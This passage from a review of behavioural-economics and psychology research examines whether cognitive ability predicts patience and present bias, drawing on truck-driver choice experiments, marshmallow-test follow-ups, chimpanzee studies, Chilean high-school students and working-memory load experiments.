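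This is good evidence that ability predicts patience even when no payment is immediate. It is weaker evidence about present bias, because the lists with a payment today also had the shortest waits. Their waits were one and five days, while the waits between two future dates were seven and 28 days.

A driver who wants $10 extra for any wait, however long it is and whenever it starts, would switch at $70 on all four lists. She has no present bias, because an immediate payment makes no difference to her. But fitting the beta-delta model to her answers gives a beta of 0.89 and a daily delta of 0.994. In the model, steady discounting over a single day reduces a payment's value very little, so the fit treats most of her $10 as present bias. The drivers' average beta was 0.90, so that average alone does not show that they gave immediate payments special weight.

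The same problem affects the relation with ability. A driver who wants only $5 extra for any wait would have an estimated beta of 0.95 and delta of 0.997, both higher than for the driver who wants $10. If more able drivers simply wanted less compensation for waiting, they would have higher betas and deltas, and ability would be about as strongly related to choices with a payment today as to choices without one. The results fit this description well, so they do not establish that ability predicts present bias.

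The method of payment could have had the opposite effect. The drivers left the school the following Friday, and paying them at the company's training site was inconvenient after that, so payments due in nine or 30 days came by post. These were the later payments on both lists without an immediate option. A driver who distrusted the post would have looked less patient on those lists, which would lower the estimated delta and could hide some present bias.

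### Numeracy, and a test of actual waiting

The working paper also shows how many more times, out of the seven choices on a list, drivers chose to wait if they scored one standard deviation higher on a test. The table gives these differences, calculated from the regression results and the spread of the test scores. The middle two columns are for the pattern test.

| Dates | Background held constant | Other two tests also held constant | Numeracy |
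|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Today or in five days | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| In two days or in nine days | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Once the researchers held numeracy and the planning game constant, the pattern test no longer significantly predicted waiting. Numeracy did predict it, whether or not one payment was immediate, and the planning game added nothing. This fits the explanation that people who are good with numbers notice a good return, but does not prove it, since numeracy also reflects schooling and general ability.

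In 2011, Burks and colleagues estimated a separate beta and delta for each driver and used both the pattern test and numeracy as predictors. Drivers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy had, on average, a beta 0.185 standard deviations higher and a delta 0.105 higher. The pattern test predicted delta (0.083) but was not significantly related to beta (0.036). Numeracy was therefore more strongly related to the estimated absence of present bias, so impulse control may still play some part. However, the difference between 0.185 and 0.105 could be due to chance, and the problem with the short waits remains.

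Each driver's estimate rests on only four switching points. By the researchers' test, 15% of the drivers had a beta significantly below 1. Another 52% showed no statistically significant discounting of any kind, though their average beta was 0.92. With so little information about each person, the test would miss many people with moderate present bias.

In another task, the drivers could earn $5 by sitting at a computer for ten minutes and doing nothing, or press a red button to leave sooner. Each press cost $1. The first shortened the wait by five minutes, the second by three, and the third by the last two. About a quarter of the drivers pressed at least once. Those with higher numeracy were less likely to press, but scores on the pattern test made no clear difference.

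Drivers with a lower beta pressed more often, even after the researchers accounted for delta and a questionnaire on impatience. Beta may therefore capture some real impulsiveness despite the design of the lists, although its correlation with not pressing was only 0.07. Pressing was also not necessarily a lapse, because the first press bought free time at $12 an hour, which some people would reasonably pay, and nobody had first stated a plan to stay.

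### Contradictory answers

Drivers with higher ability also chose more consistently. The researchers counted drivers as consistent if they switched at most once on every list. For choices about time, the share who were consistent was about 15 percentage points higher in the top quarter on the pattern test than in the bottom quarter. For choices between a certain sum and a lottery, the gap was about 25 points. When the researchers analyzed all three tests together, numeracy and the pattern test each predicted consistent choices about time, but the planning game did not.

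This result concerns errors within one session, not changed plans. Careless answers may therefore distort the estimated betas and so create the link with ability, but the published correlations suggest that they can explain only part of that link. Choice consistency correlated at 0.214 with the pattern test and at 0.172 with beta. Holding consistency constant reduces the correlation between the pattern test and beta from 0.139 to about 0.11. But a driver can make errors and still switch only once, so this adjustment does not remove all noise. Burks and colleagues propose that noise affects how people value delayed rewards.

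### Who stayed for a year

Most trainees borrowed the cost of their training from the company. The company cancelled the debt if they stayed for 12 months after training, but demanded the full sum if they left earlier. The training was worth between $3,500 and $5,000, a large amount for people with their incomes. Even so, two-thirds left before the 12 months were up, including 11% who never finished the training.

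More able drivers stayed longer. Drivers in the top quarter on the pattern test were roughly twice as likely to stay for six months as those in the bottom quarter. The planning game predicted staying even more clearly. With the pattern test and background held constant, drivers with the highest possible score on the game left at a rate 41% lower, at any given time, than drivers with the lowest. In the working paper's separate analyses, the rate was 65% lower during training and 36% lower afterwards.

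Burks and colleagues suggest two reasons. Drivers who plan well are better at working out beforehand whether the job will suit them. They are also better at the job itself, which involves planning long routes around deadlines, traffic and legal limits on driving hours.

A new driver learns a great deal in the first months, which can justify leaving early even though he presumably planned to stay for a year when he signed the contract. The job often involved 60-hour weeks and two weeks or more away from home, with pay by the mile, so a driver might discover that he earned too little or missed his family. About a quarter of those who left had been dismissed. In the working paper, the top fifth on numeracy also left sooner than the next fifth, perhaps because they could find better jobs.

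Present bias explains very little of why more able drivers stayed, at least as the choice lists measured it. Staying for six months correlated at 0.183 with the pattern test, 0.055 with beta and 0.011 with delta. After allowing for the pattern test, beta predicts staying with a standardised coefficient of about 0.03. The part of the relation between ability and staying that runs through beta is therefore

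0.139 × 0.03 ≈ 0.004

This is about 2% of 0.183. Measuring beta better would raise the figure, but present bias could explain most of the relation only if beta were extremely unreliable. The 2011 analysis of leaving within 12 months is consistent with this. The pattern test clearly predicted leaving, beta did so only at the 10% significance level, and delta did not.

### Surveys of many traits at once

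Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, analysed data from 845 American adults who answered the same questions twice, about three years apart. The questions covered 17 biases and four cognitive skills: general reasoning, numeracy, financial literacy and executive function. One measure of present bias was about consumption and drew on Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. The other was about money and had people divide hypothetical budgets between an earlier and a later date.

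After a correction for measurement error, the average correlation between a cognitive skill and a bias was −0.25. This average covers many biases, including overconfidence, mistakes about probability and underestimating compound growth, so it does not show how strongly cognitive skills correlate with present bias in particular. The measures of some of these biases are close to being ability tests themselves. Two of the biases, loss aversion and a dislike of unknown probabilities, were stronger among people with higher skills.

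Stango and Zinman also used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that tend to vary together. Cognitive skills grouped with overconfidence and mathematical errors. Both measures of present bias grouped with impatience, and present bias in consumption also grouped with forgetfulness, inattention and low conscientiousness. In these data, present bias seems to have more in common with impatience and inattention than with poor reasoning.

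That conclusion needs some caution because Stango and Zinman calculated both patience and present bias for money from the same type of budget question, so a careless answer could affect both and make them look more alike. Their method also allows the groups to correlate, so ability could still be related to present bias. The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement too. The 2020 analysis has eight, while the journal version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2023), reduces the 17 biases and three measures of risk and time preference to four groups.

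*From Proliferation to Parsimony in Behavioral Economics* (Stango, Yoong and Zinman, 2016), an earlier analysis of the survey's first round, gives a rough idea of how strong the relation could be. It used cognitive skills, demographic background, standard measures of patience and risk aversion, and time spent on the survey to predict each bias. Together, these predictors explained less than 10% of the variation for 12 of the 17 measures and more than 20% for only one. If present bias is among the 12, its correlation with the best combination of these predictors is below about 0.32, and its correlation with cognitive skills alone is probably weaker. Random error in the answers lowers these percentages, so the relation between cognitive skills and true present bias could be somewhat stronger.

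In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured 21 traits, including patience but not present bias, in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, mostly with real payments. Patience clustered with unwillingness to pay to punish others, and people with higher cognitive ability scored higher on this combination. This supports a link between ability and patience, although the combination mostly reflects attitudes to punishment.

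The researchers left out present bias because their earlier survey had found little or none. They suggest the survey may have found so little because participants earned points they usually couldn't convert into consumption immediately.

Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva measured 11 behaviours, including present bias, in a laboratory experiment with 190 students. The 2015 version of their study, *Is it All Connected?*, reports little relation between intelligence and economic behaviour in general. In a sample of only 190 students, a relation as weak as the 0.14 between the pattern test and beta among the drivers would usually not be statistically significant.

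### Choices observed on two dates

Very few studies have tested whether cognitive ability predicts who keeps to an earlier plan when the date arrives. Halevy measured how often students changed their choices when they chose again four weeks later, and Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger let people revise their earlier plans for unpleasant work. Neither experiment was designed to compare people of different ability.

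Even with an ability test, Halevy's study would have been too small to settle whether ability predicts time-consistent choice. With the 117 students in its main analysis, a correlation would have to be about 0.26 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and most correlations between ability and patience are weaker than that. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, they would need about 400 people, ideally from the general population.

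Stango and Zinman asked the same people the same questions in two survey rounds, three years apart. In each round, people chose between dates counted from the day of that round, so comparing the rounds shows whether their preferences stayed stable, which Halevy calls time invariance. To test time consistency, the second round would have to offer the actual payments that people had planned for in the first.

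The drivers' estimates at least suggest what such a study might find. Suppose two drivers both have a daily delta of 0.99, but the more able one has a beta of 0.93 and the other a beta of 0.87. Each plans whether to take a smaller sum on a future date or $80 a week later. When the date arrives, the more able driver will abandon a plan to wait if the smaller sum is between about $69 and $75. For the other driver, the range is about $65 to $75, roughly twice as wide. If these betas are accurate, ability should predict fewer reversals. If they mostly reflect a fixed reluctance to wait, as the design of the lists allows, neither driver will reverse, and the more able one will just be more patient.

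### Foreseeing one's own reversals

People with present bias can limit the damage if they know about it. Economists describe this awareness with the beta a person expects to have in the future, often written β̂ (beta-hat). Someone who is fully aware of their bias has a β̂ equal to their true beta, and someone who expects no present bias has a β̂ of 1.

Ben, with his beta of 0.7 and delta of 1, plans to wait for $120 in week 5 instead of taking $100 in week 4, because waiting is worth $14 more to him today. If he knows he will take the $100 when it comes, he should be willing to pay up to $14 today for a contract that makes him wait. But if his β̂ is 0.9, he expects to value the later payment at $108 in week 4 and to wait without a contract, so he will pay nothing for one and then take the $100. For this pair of payments, he foresees the reversal only if his β̂ is below 100/120, or about 0.83.

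It is hard to learn much from who uses commitment devices. Suppose higher ability made people both less present-biased and more aware of the bias they still had. Greater awareness would increase their demand for commitment, but weaker bias would reduce it. Researchers could learn more by comparing people with similar levels of present bias, or by asking people to predict their later choices and then checking the predictions.

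There is little direct evidence of this kind on cognitive ability. The drivers' training contract penalised anyone who left early, but the drivers accepted the penalty to get training without paying for it in advance, so the contract does not count as a commitment device chosen for self-control.

The planning game result is a little more informative. Low scores on the game predicted exits during training especially well. Drivers who left at this stage did so after it was too late to cancel the credit agreement, and Burks and colleagues see this as a sign that they had failed to anticipate how the job would suit them. But misjudging a job is different from failing to foresee one's own present bias, and some of these trainees left because they failed a required part of the course.

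The drivers did make one set of predictions that the researchers could check, but it was about other people. In a game between two players, the first could keep $5 or send it to the second, who could then send money back. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. On average, the drivers guessed that 50% would send the $5, but 67% did. Drivers who scored higher on the pattern test more accurately guessed how many would send it and how much second players would return after receiving money. They were no better at predicting how much second players would send after receiving nothing, and the top quarter of scorers clearly underestimated it.

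In Stango and Zinman's survey, people with lower cognitive skills were more likely to overestimate their performance and their rank. If that overconfidence extends to self-control, they would also be less likely to foresee their own reversals. This evidence is indirect, because someone can misjudge a test score and still know from experience that they will spend money as soon as it arrives.

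## Children and chimpanzees who wait for a larger reward

The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues developed the marshmallow test at Stanford University. In it, young children sit alone with little to distract them while they wait for a larger reward, and they can give up at any moment. This is harder than filling in a choice list, where people only have to decide once. The marshmallow test can show whether cognitive ability is related to waiting when the task involves no money and hardly any arithmetic.

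### The waiting task

*Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification* (Shoda, Mischel and Peake, 1990) describes a test in which an experimenter shows a child two rewards, such as one marshmallow and two, and asks which the child prefers. The experimenter then leaves the room. A child who waits until the experimenter returns gets the preferred reward. The child can ring a bell to bring the experimenter back at once, but then gets only the other reward. The experimenter checks that the child understands these rules, and ends the test after 15 or 20 minutes if the child has not rung the bell.

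In the marshmallow test, how long a child waits before ringing the bell reflects both patience and the ability to stick to a choice. A child who rings immediately may never have intended to wait, which is impatience. A child who settles down to wait but rings after eight minutes has dropped a plan. That could reflect time inconsistency, or it could be a sensible response to a longer wait than expected, since the instructions do not say how long the wait will be. A child who expected the experimenter back in two minutes may sensibly conclude by the eighth that the second marshmallow isn't worth it. Waiting time alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the test does not give a clean measure of time consistency.

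### One condition out of four

Between 1968 and 1974, 653 children at Stanford's nursery school took part in versions of the task. Most were the children of university staff and students, and those in the follow-up had been four years and four months old on average when tested. In the 1980s, Shoda and colleagues wrote to the parents, and 94 of them reported their child's SAT scores. In the original experiments, researchers had varied whether the children could see the treats and whether the experimenter suggested something to think about. The table gives the correlation between waiting time and SAT scores in each condition.

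| Treats | Suggested thoughts | Children | Verbal SAT | Mathematics SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 35 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Covered | No | 33 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Visible | Yes | 14 | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Covered | Yes | 12 | −0.21 | −0.23 |

Frederick stresses this pattern in his 2005 review of earlier evidence because popular accounts usually mention only the first row. The correlations in the other three rows are negative but not significant. The average correlation across all four conditions, weighted by sample size, is only about 0.03 for the verbal test and 0.04 for mathematics.

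Shoda and colleagues expected the first condition to be the informative one, because earlier experiments had shown that children struggle to wait when they can see the treats unless they distract themselves. In the follow-up sample, children without suggestions waited about six minutes on average when they could see the treats and almost ten when they could not. When the treats were out of sight, the children needed no special strategy, so waiting time may have depended more on how much they wanted the reward. The difference between the first two rows supports this explanation. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance for mathematics, and would do so about once in 40 times for the verbal test.

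The size of the relation is much less certain. With 35 children, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.66 for the verbal test and from 0.29 to 0.76 for mathematics. The verbal correlation was 0.74 among the 18 girls but only 0.02 among the 17 boys. Shoda and colleagues urged caution about these results and suggested that a stable family environment might contribute to both waiting and later scores.

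### A larger sample

*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used data on 918 American children whom another project had followed from birth at ten sites. The children did the task at four and a half, with the treats visible and no suggestions, as in the informative condition at Stanford. At 15 they took tests of mathematical problem solving and reading comprehension, and the researchers averaged their scores into one measure of achievement.

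The experimenters ended the wait after seven minutes, and 68% of the children whose mothers had a college degree lasted that long. Watts and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 552 children whose mothers had no degree, of whom 45% reached the limit. In this group, children who waited one standard deviation longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher at age 15, which is about half the average of the two Stanford correlations.

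Watts and colleagues then compared children with similar backgrounds. They held constant family income, the mother's education and vocabulary, the child's sex, race, birth weight and temperament, and an observer's ratings of the home. They also held constant the child's scores on tests of mental development at two and knowledge of letters and numbers at three. The association fell from 0.24 to 0.08. It fell again to 0.05, which is not significant, when they added tests of reading, mathematics, vocabulary and memory and ratings of behaviour problems, all from age four and a half. Among children of mothers with degrees, the figures were 0.17, 0.06 and 0.01, but these estimates are less precise.

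The relation was also far from linear. Each cell below shows how many standard deviations higher a group scored at age 15 than the 23% of children who had waited less than 20 seconds.

| Time waited | No controls | Background and ability up to age three | Abilities and behaviour at four and a half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds to 2 minutes | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 7 minutes | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
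| The full 7 minutes | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With background and early ability held constant, children who waited at least 20 seconds did better than those who didn't, but waiting the full seven minutes was no better than giving up between 20 seconds and two minutes. The seven-minute limit is therefore less worrying, because a longer test would only have distinguished among children who waited the full seven minutes.

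### Confounder or mechanism

Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2020), in *Re-Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, dispute the replication's choice of controls and object that its seven-minute limit hides differences between children. (Armin Falk also led the survey of patience in 76 countries.) In a press release from LMU Munich, Kosse says the replication confirms the Stanford result, with a somewhat weaker effect. In the blog post *The marshmallow test held up OK*, Collins also defends the original finding but accepts that the new evidence challenges its interpretation.

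The Stanford correlations had no controls, so they should be compared with 0.24, which is clearly above zero. The time limit explains little of the remaining gap. If waiting times would otherwise follow a bell curve, capping the top 45% of them shrinks a correlation by about 12%, so a longer test might have given about 0.27.

The dispute about controls depends on whether early ability is a cause or a result of being able to wait. If higher ability leads children both to wait longer and to do better at school, it is a confounder, and researchers who want to know whether waiting itself matters should hold it constant. But if children who can wait learn more because of it, their higher ability at four and a half is part of how waiting helps, and holding it constant removes some of the effect researchers want to measure.

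The correlations cannot settle this. Among all 918 children, waiting time correlated at 0.30 with achievement at 15 and at 0.37 with mathematics at four and a half. Suppose that early mathematics correlates at 0.6 with later achievement. Holding early mathematics constant would then reduce the association between waiting and later achievement to

(0.30 − 0.37 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.37²) ≈ 0.09

The result is the same whether ability produced the waiting or the habit of waiting produced the ability.

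Among children whose mothers had no degree, those who later waited the full seven minutes had scored an average of 94 on the test of mental development at age two, compared with 86 for the others. How long they waited cannot have caused a difference that existed two and a half years earlier, although some early form of self-control could have contributed to both. Abilities at four and a half are more plausibly part of the mechanism, but adjusting for them lowered the association only from 0.08 to 0.05. Most of the overall fall in the association came from adjusting for background and earlier abilities, which are less likely to be part of the mechanism.

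The two sides mainly disagree about whether waiting predicts achievement in its own right. Ability and waiting are linked whichever side is right, and this link is part of the reason the controls have such a large effect. Waiting's correlation with early mathematics (0.37) is stronger than most correlations between ability and patience among adults. It is also stronger than waiting's correlations with attention (0.22), impulsivity (−0.30) and adults' ratings of self-control (0.24), which suggests that the marshmallow test is partly a test of cognitive ability.

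### The same children as adults

In the American project, 702 participants answered questions at age 26 about their education, earnings, debts, health and behaviour. Those who had waited longer at age four and a half tended to have more education (a correlation of 0.17) and a lower body mass index (−0.17). Waiting time did not significantly predict any of the seven other outcomes, including earnings and self-rated impulsiveness.

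The association with education fell to 0.04 when the researchers held constant only the child's race, age and research site, the family's income, and the mother's age, education and vocabulary. None of these variables measures the child's own ability, so the objection about mechanisms does not apply. But they are not purely environmental, because a mother's vocabulary partly reflects genes that her child may inherit.

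The link with body mass was more persistent. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had waited the full seven minutes still had a lower body mass index after the researchers applied every control. The link may reflect restraint with food in particular, or it may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, a study that followed the Stanford nursery children into their 40s, with Mischel among the researchers, found that waiting time did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, high-interest debt and a tendency to procrastinate. Procrastination is the outcome closest to time consistency, so this result does not support the idea that children who wait for a second marshmallow become adults who keep to their plans. But participants' average net worth was $1.8 million, and a relation is harder to detect in such an unusual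 group.

### Three possible causes

Cognitive ability could help children wait by helping them think of strategies, such as singing a song or looking away from the marshmallow. The Stanford results fit this account because waiting predicted SAT scores only when children had to find their own strategy. The 20-second threshold in the larger sample fits it less well, since so short a wait doesn't require an ingenious strategy. Watts and colleagues think that impulse control may matter more. However, controlling for scores on a computer test of attention and impulsivity reduced the advantage of children who waited longer by only about a quarter. Some children who rang the bell within seconds may not have wanted more of the treat.

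Patience could also improve ability. Children who tolerate waiting may listen for longer in class and persist with hard problems, and so score higher on later tests. If so, children who waited longer should pull ahead of others who had the same abilities at four and a half. The estimate of 0.05 (95% interval about −0.01 to 0.11) is consistent with at most a small advantage. The association also did not grow during the school years, as it should have if the benefits accumulated. Without controls, it was 0.28 in first grade and 0.24 at 15. However, a single attempt at the waiting task is a noisy measure, which makes any effect look smaller.

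The Stanford researchers suggest that patience may involve broader skills. After they accounted for SAT scores, children who had waited longer with the treats visible still received higher ratings from their parents for self-control in frustrating situations (a correlation of 0.47). This result came from fewer than 30 children, and Watts and colleagues found almost no relation between waiting and mothers' reports of behaviour problems at age 15.

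Family circumstances could produce both longer waits and higher scores. Wealthier parents can buy more books, and their children may have less reason to take a treat right away. Children also learn at home whether adults keep their promises. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* reports an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition. After failed commitments, they waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been negative and 394 seconds if it had been positive. These gaps between experimental groups are hard to attribute to ability and show that trust can affect waiting. The experiment does not show how much of the ordinary difference between children comes from trust.

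The follow-up at age 26 is the clearest evidence for this explanation, because adjusting for family measures alone removed about three-quarters of the association with education. The early test scores are consistent with ability mattering too. Able children more often grow up in families with more money and educated parents, so a study that only observes children cannot fully separate the two influences. Experiments that change children's schooling or people's mental resources test them more directly. Of the three explanations, the idea that waiting itself makes children more able has the least support here.

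### Chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have no savings or schooling, so studying them can rule out some explanations that are hard to exclude in people. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees the hybrid delay task, which measures both how an animal chooses between rewards at different times and whether it can keep waiting after it has chosen. The chimpanzees also took a battery of social and cognitive tests, from which researchers can estimate general intelligence (g) much as they do in people.

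Chimpanzees with higher general intelligence (g) tended to show more self-control, which Beran and Hopkins describe as the same relation found in humans. Neither skill with interest rates nor a shortage of cash can explain this result in chimpanzees, so if it is sound, the connection between ability and waiting does not depend entirely on human institutions.

The two scores may have other shared causes. An animal that is calm around people, attentive and keen on food may do well on any test an experimenter offers. Chimpanzees also differ in how they grew up, which could influence both scores much as family background may in children. The study is also observational, so it cannot show whether intelligence helps the animals wait.

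Forty animals are also too few to measure the strength of the relation precisely. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant, and a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.23, the average in the 2008 meta-analysis of human studies, only about 30% of studies of this size would find a significant correlation, and their estimates would be too high.

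Research on other species has the same difficulty. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022) cite evidence of a link between self-control and intelligence in cuttlefish. They gave ten Eurasian jays a waiting task and five tests of memory and learning. With ten birds, only a correlation above about 0.63 would be statistically significant.

The hybrid task could still be more informative about time consistency than most human studies, because it distinguishes chimpanzees that choose the larger reward and then abandon that choice from those that are impatient and take the smaller reward from the start. Researchers could test whether g predicts the two behaviours equally well, but they would need many more animals.

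## Chilean students and experiments that change cognitive resources

Studying people who went to the same school removes some of the background differences that could explain the link between ability and patience. An experiment can go further by changing how much mental capacity people have available when they choose. *Who is “Behavioral”?* (Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, 2012; journal version 2013) uses both methods at a high school in Santiago, Chile. Most of its evidence concerns patience, but one group of students also answered a second choice list that bears indirectly on present bias.

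### Small sums and a one-week wait

The first group was the 92 final-year students, out of a class of 160, whose parents had returned a consent form. Most had entered the school at age four or five, and more than 80% had received their entire formal education there. The researchers measured ability by students' average maths score on monthly practice papers for the national university entrance exam. Scores ranged from the 32nd to the 99th percentile of everyone who sits the exam, so the students differed widely in ability despite their similar schooling.

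Each student chose six times between 500 pesos (79 cents) "right now" and another sum a week later. The later sum rose from 450 to 950 pesos in steps of 100, and a die roll decided which choice was paid. The researchers then counted how many of a student's choices matched those of a perfectly patient person, who would refuse the 450 pesos but wait for every larger sum. They handed out the cash at school, and 90 of the 92 students said they had believed the later payment would come. Even students who chose "right now" received their money at lunch the next day, so these choices may understate any present bias.

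Waiting for 550 pesos earns 10% in a week. Over a year of such weeks, money would grow by a factor of

1.10⁵² ≈ 142

Someone who discounted everything at this rate would value $100 in a year at about 70 cents today. Few students preparing for a university entrance exam can care so little about next year. A student who refused the 550 pesos may have been present-biased or short of cash that week, or may have thought an extra 8 cents was not worth the wait. Refusing for the last reason is not obviously a mistake, although Benjamin and colleagues treat the refusal as one.

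The researchers repeated the study a year later with 81 students from the next final-year class. The table shows the share of students who were patient in every row, and how many percentage points higher this share was for students who scored one standard deviation higher in maths.

| Choice | Students | Patient in every row | Difference by maths score | Same, with background held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
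| Now or in one week, first class | 92 | 28% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Now or in one week, second class | 81 | 22% | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| In four or five weeks, second class | 81 | 30% | 5.9 | 5.1 |

More able students were more patient in both classes when one payment was due now. With the two classes combined, the statistical model gives a coefficient (b) of 0.28 for the maths score. The model assumes that patience varies continuously beneath the six answers, so the coefficient implies a correlation of about

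b / √(1 + b²) = 0.28 / √(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 0.27

This is close to the average of 0.23 in the 2008 meta-analysis, although these students had much more similar schooling than most samples. Differences between schools are therefore unlikely to fully explain the relation.

### Family background and arithmetic

Family wealth does not seem to explain the link either. For the second class, the researchers held constant each student's sex, both parents' years of schooling, the household's monthly income and the value of the family's cars. The estimate barely changed, whereas similar adjustments reduced the estimates by a quarter or more in the German and American samples. This may be because families at a single selective school differ less from one another. The controls are also incomplete, because about a quarter of the parents did not report their income or cars, and the researchers gave these families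 the average value.

Comparing siblings is a stricter way to hold family background constant. The Chilean study included too few siblings for a precise estimate, but *Who is “Behavioral”?* (Benjamin and Shapiro, 2005), an early draft of the same paper, compared siblings in a national survey of 12,686 Americans. With income held constant, siblings who scored ten percentile points higher on a military aptitude test were 1.5 percentage points more likely to own more than they owed and 1.3 points less likely to smoke daily. The relation with obesity was no longer significant. Because saving and smoking depend on much besides patience, these results only indirectly support a link between cognitive ability and patience.

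The students could compare the sums on the list. Only three of the 81 in the second class chose 450 pesos in a week over 500 now. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that an inability to calculate does not explain the results, but they accept that students with higher ability may be more likely to calculate without being asked. Some students may also have treated the choice in isolation, as if they had no other money to spend that week.

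The school's records allowed a rough test of whether ability comes before patience. In the first class, students whose primary-school maths grades were one standard deviation higher were 8 percentage points more likely to be fully patient at the end of high school. Benjamin and Shapiro, who had data only on this class, saw the result as evidence against the idea that patient students simply acquire more skill. In the second class, the difference was 0.1 percentage points. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but together they are much weaker evidence than the first seemed to be on its own. Primary-school grades may also already reflect patience.

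### Does ability matter more when money is available now?

Some economists model decisions as the product of two systems, a patient, deliberating one and an impulsive one that responds to immediate rewards. In these models, cognitive resources strengthen the patient system's influence, so ability should predict choices between now and next week but not between two future weeks. The second class's results tentatively support this prediction. The relation between maths scores and patience was about twice as strong when one payment was due now as when the payments were due in four and five weeks, and in the latter case it was not significant.

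However, the difference between these two relations could easily be due to chance. Abler students less often combined an impatient choice between now and next week with a patient choice between the later two dates, but this difference was small and also not significant. The much larger study of truck drivers found that ability predicted patience about equally well with and without an immediate payment, and the Chilean results are too imprecise to outweigh that finding. They also do not test time consistency directly, because no student chose again when week four arrived.

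### The most able students

High ability did not guarantee patient choices. In a pilot study with Harvard undergraduates, only 67% of those with a perfect 800 on the maths SAT turned down the immediate money in every row.

That figure rests on roughly a dozen students. On the Harvard list, students chose between $5 now and sums from $5.05 to $6.15 in a week, so anyone who would not wait a week for an extra five cents counted as not fully patient. They had only 15 seconds to answer all six questions. The result shows that very able people do not always maximise the money on offer, but it is weak evidence that many of them are seriously impatient.

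### Remembering digits and giving reasons

In the Chilean experiments, the researchers tried to change how students made their choices. They recruited 37 students from the year below and had about half memorise seven digits before each set of questions and recall them afterwards. This task, which psychologists call a cognitive load, occupies working memory for a few minutes without changing a person's underlying ability.

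Cognitive load had almost no measurable effect on patience. It reduced the share of students who were fully patient when choosing between payments now and next week by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 22 points lower to 20 points higher. When the choice was between payments in four and five weeks, it raised the share by 6 points, also not a significant change. The experiment could have missed a large effect, because that first interval includes a reduction in patience as big as the usual difference between students two and a half standard deviations apart in maths.

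Remembering the digits may also have put too little load on working memory. Students under load did slightly better than the others on one maths quiz and slightly worse on another, although both quizzes should have required working memory. Load clearly affected only choices between gambles, making students more cautious.

The other intervention asked students to write down a reason for each choice. Among the 20 students who had not been under cognitive load when they first answered the questions, the average number of patient choices rose from 4.25 to 5.05 out of six (p = 0.006). This is the study's best evidence that thinking harder makes people more patient, but no comparison group answered the same questions twice without giving reasons, which is a serious weakness. Practice could have produced some of the increase, and being asked for reasons may have suggested to students that waiting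 was the easiest answer to defend.

Giving reasons changed how much thought the students put into a choice, but not their cognitive ability. If the effect is real, some students could think of reasons to wait but did not usually look for them.

### How the conclusion changed between drafts

The 2005 draft used a different experiment and reached a different conclusion about cause. Benjamin and Shapiro had 60 undergraduates, nearly all from Harvard, make their choices while piano notes played, and half had to count how often a certain sequence of notes occurred. Students who were counting solved about 0.7 fewer problems on a six-question maths test, a difference significant only at the 10% level. But they were no less patient and, if anything, slightly more so.

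Benjamin and Shapiro concluded that abler people have probably learned better rules of thumb, which they can apply even when distracted, and do not reason their way to patience on the spot. An intermediate version by Brown, Shapiro and Benjamin, circulated under the same title, describes the effect of cognitive load on impatience as similar to its effect on caution but statistically weaker. The final paper calls its two interventions "suggestive evidence of a possible causal impact" of cognitive resources on preferences.

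This change in wording does not reflect stronger evidence that load makes people impatient. The Harvard task appeared to disrupt students' thinking but did not reduce their patience. The Chilean task that replaced it did not reliably disrupt even students' maths. The final paper's suggestive evidence on patience comes almost entirely from the 20 students who gave reasons.

### Impatience or random answers under load

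The most debated finding comes from Hinson, Jameson and Whitney's *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory* (2003). Participants chose between a smaller sum now ($100 to $1,000) and a larger sum ($1,200 to $2,000) after a delay of one week to two years. When they had to remember five digits while choosing, their average discounting parameter, k, was 0.646, compared with 0.301 in the control condition. Hinson and colleagues concluded that burdening working memory makes people more impulsive.

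Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard (2006), in *Does working memory load lead to greater impulsivity?*, reanalysed the data from this experiment and offered another explanation. The average k had doubled, but the share of immediate rewards that people chose had risen only from 25% to 30%. Random answers could cause such a rise. Someone who picks at random takes the immediate reward half the time, so if a proportion p of all answers became random, the share would be

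(1 − p) × 25% + p × 50%

This equals 30% when p is 20%. The same number of random answers would have made an impatient group look more patient, lowering its share of immediate choices from 75% to 70%.

To tell the explanations apart, Franco-Watkins and colleagues counted the choices that did not fit each person's estimated k. If load only made people more impatient, their choices should fit a higher k as well as they had fitted the lower one. But the people whose k rose most also made the most choices that did not fit (a correlation of 0.88). Three people accounted for much of the rise in average k. Under load, they chose the immediate reward 51% of the time, about what random choice would produce. Without them, the correlation was still 0.53.

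Hinson and Whitney replied that the correlation was no longer significant once they removed a fourth unusual participant. In their final experiment, which used real money, load again increased discounting, but they found no such correlation. Franco-Watkins and colleagues answered that the fourth person was not extreme enough to leave out, and that a few participants again accounted for the smaller increase in the final experiment. Random answers explain the first experiment well but the final one less clearly, so these data do not rule out a real effect on patience.

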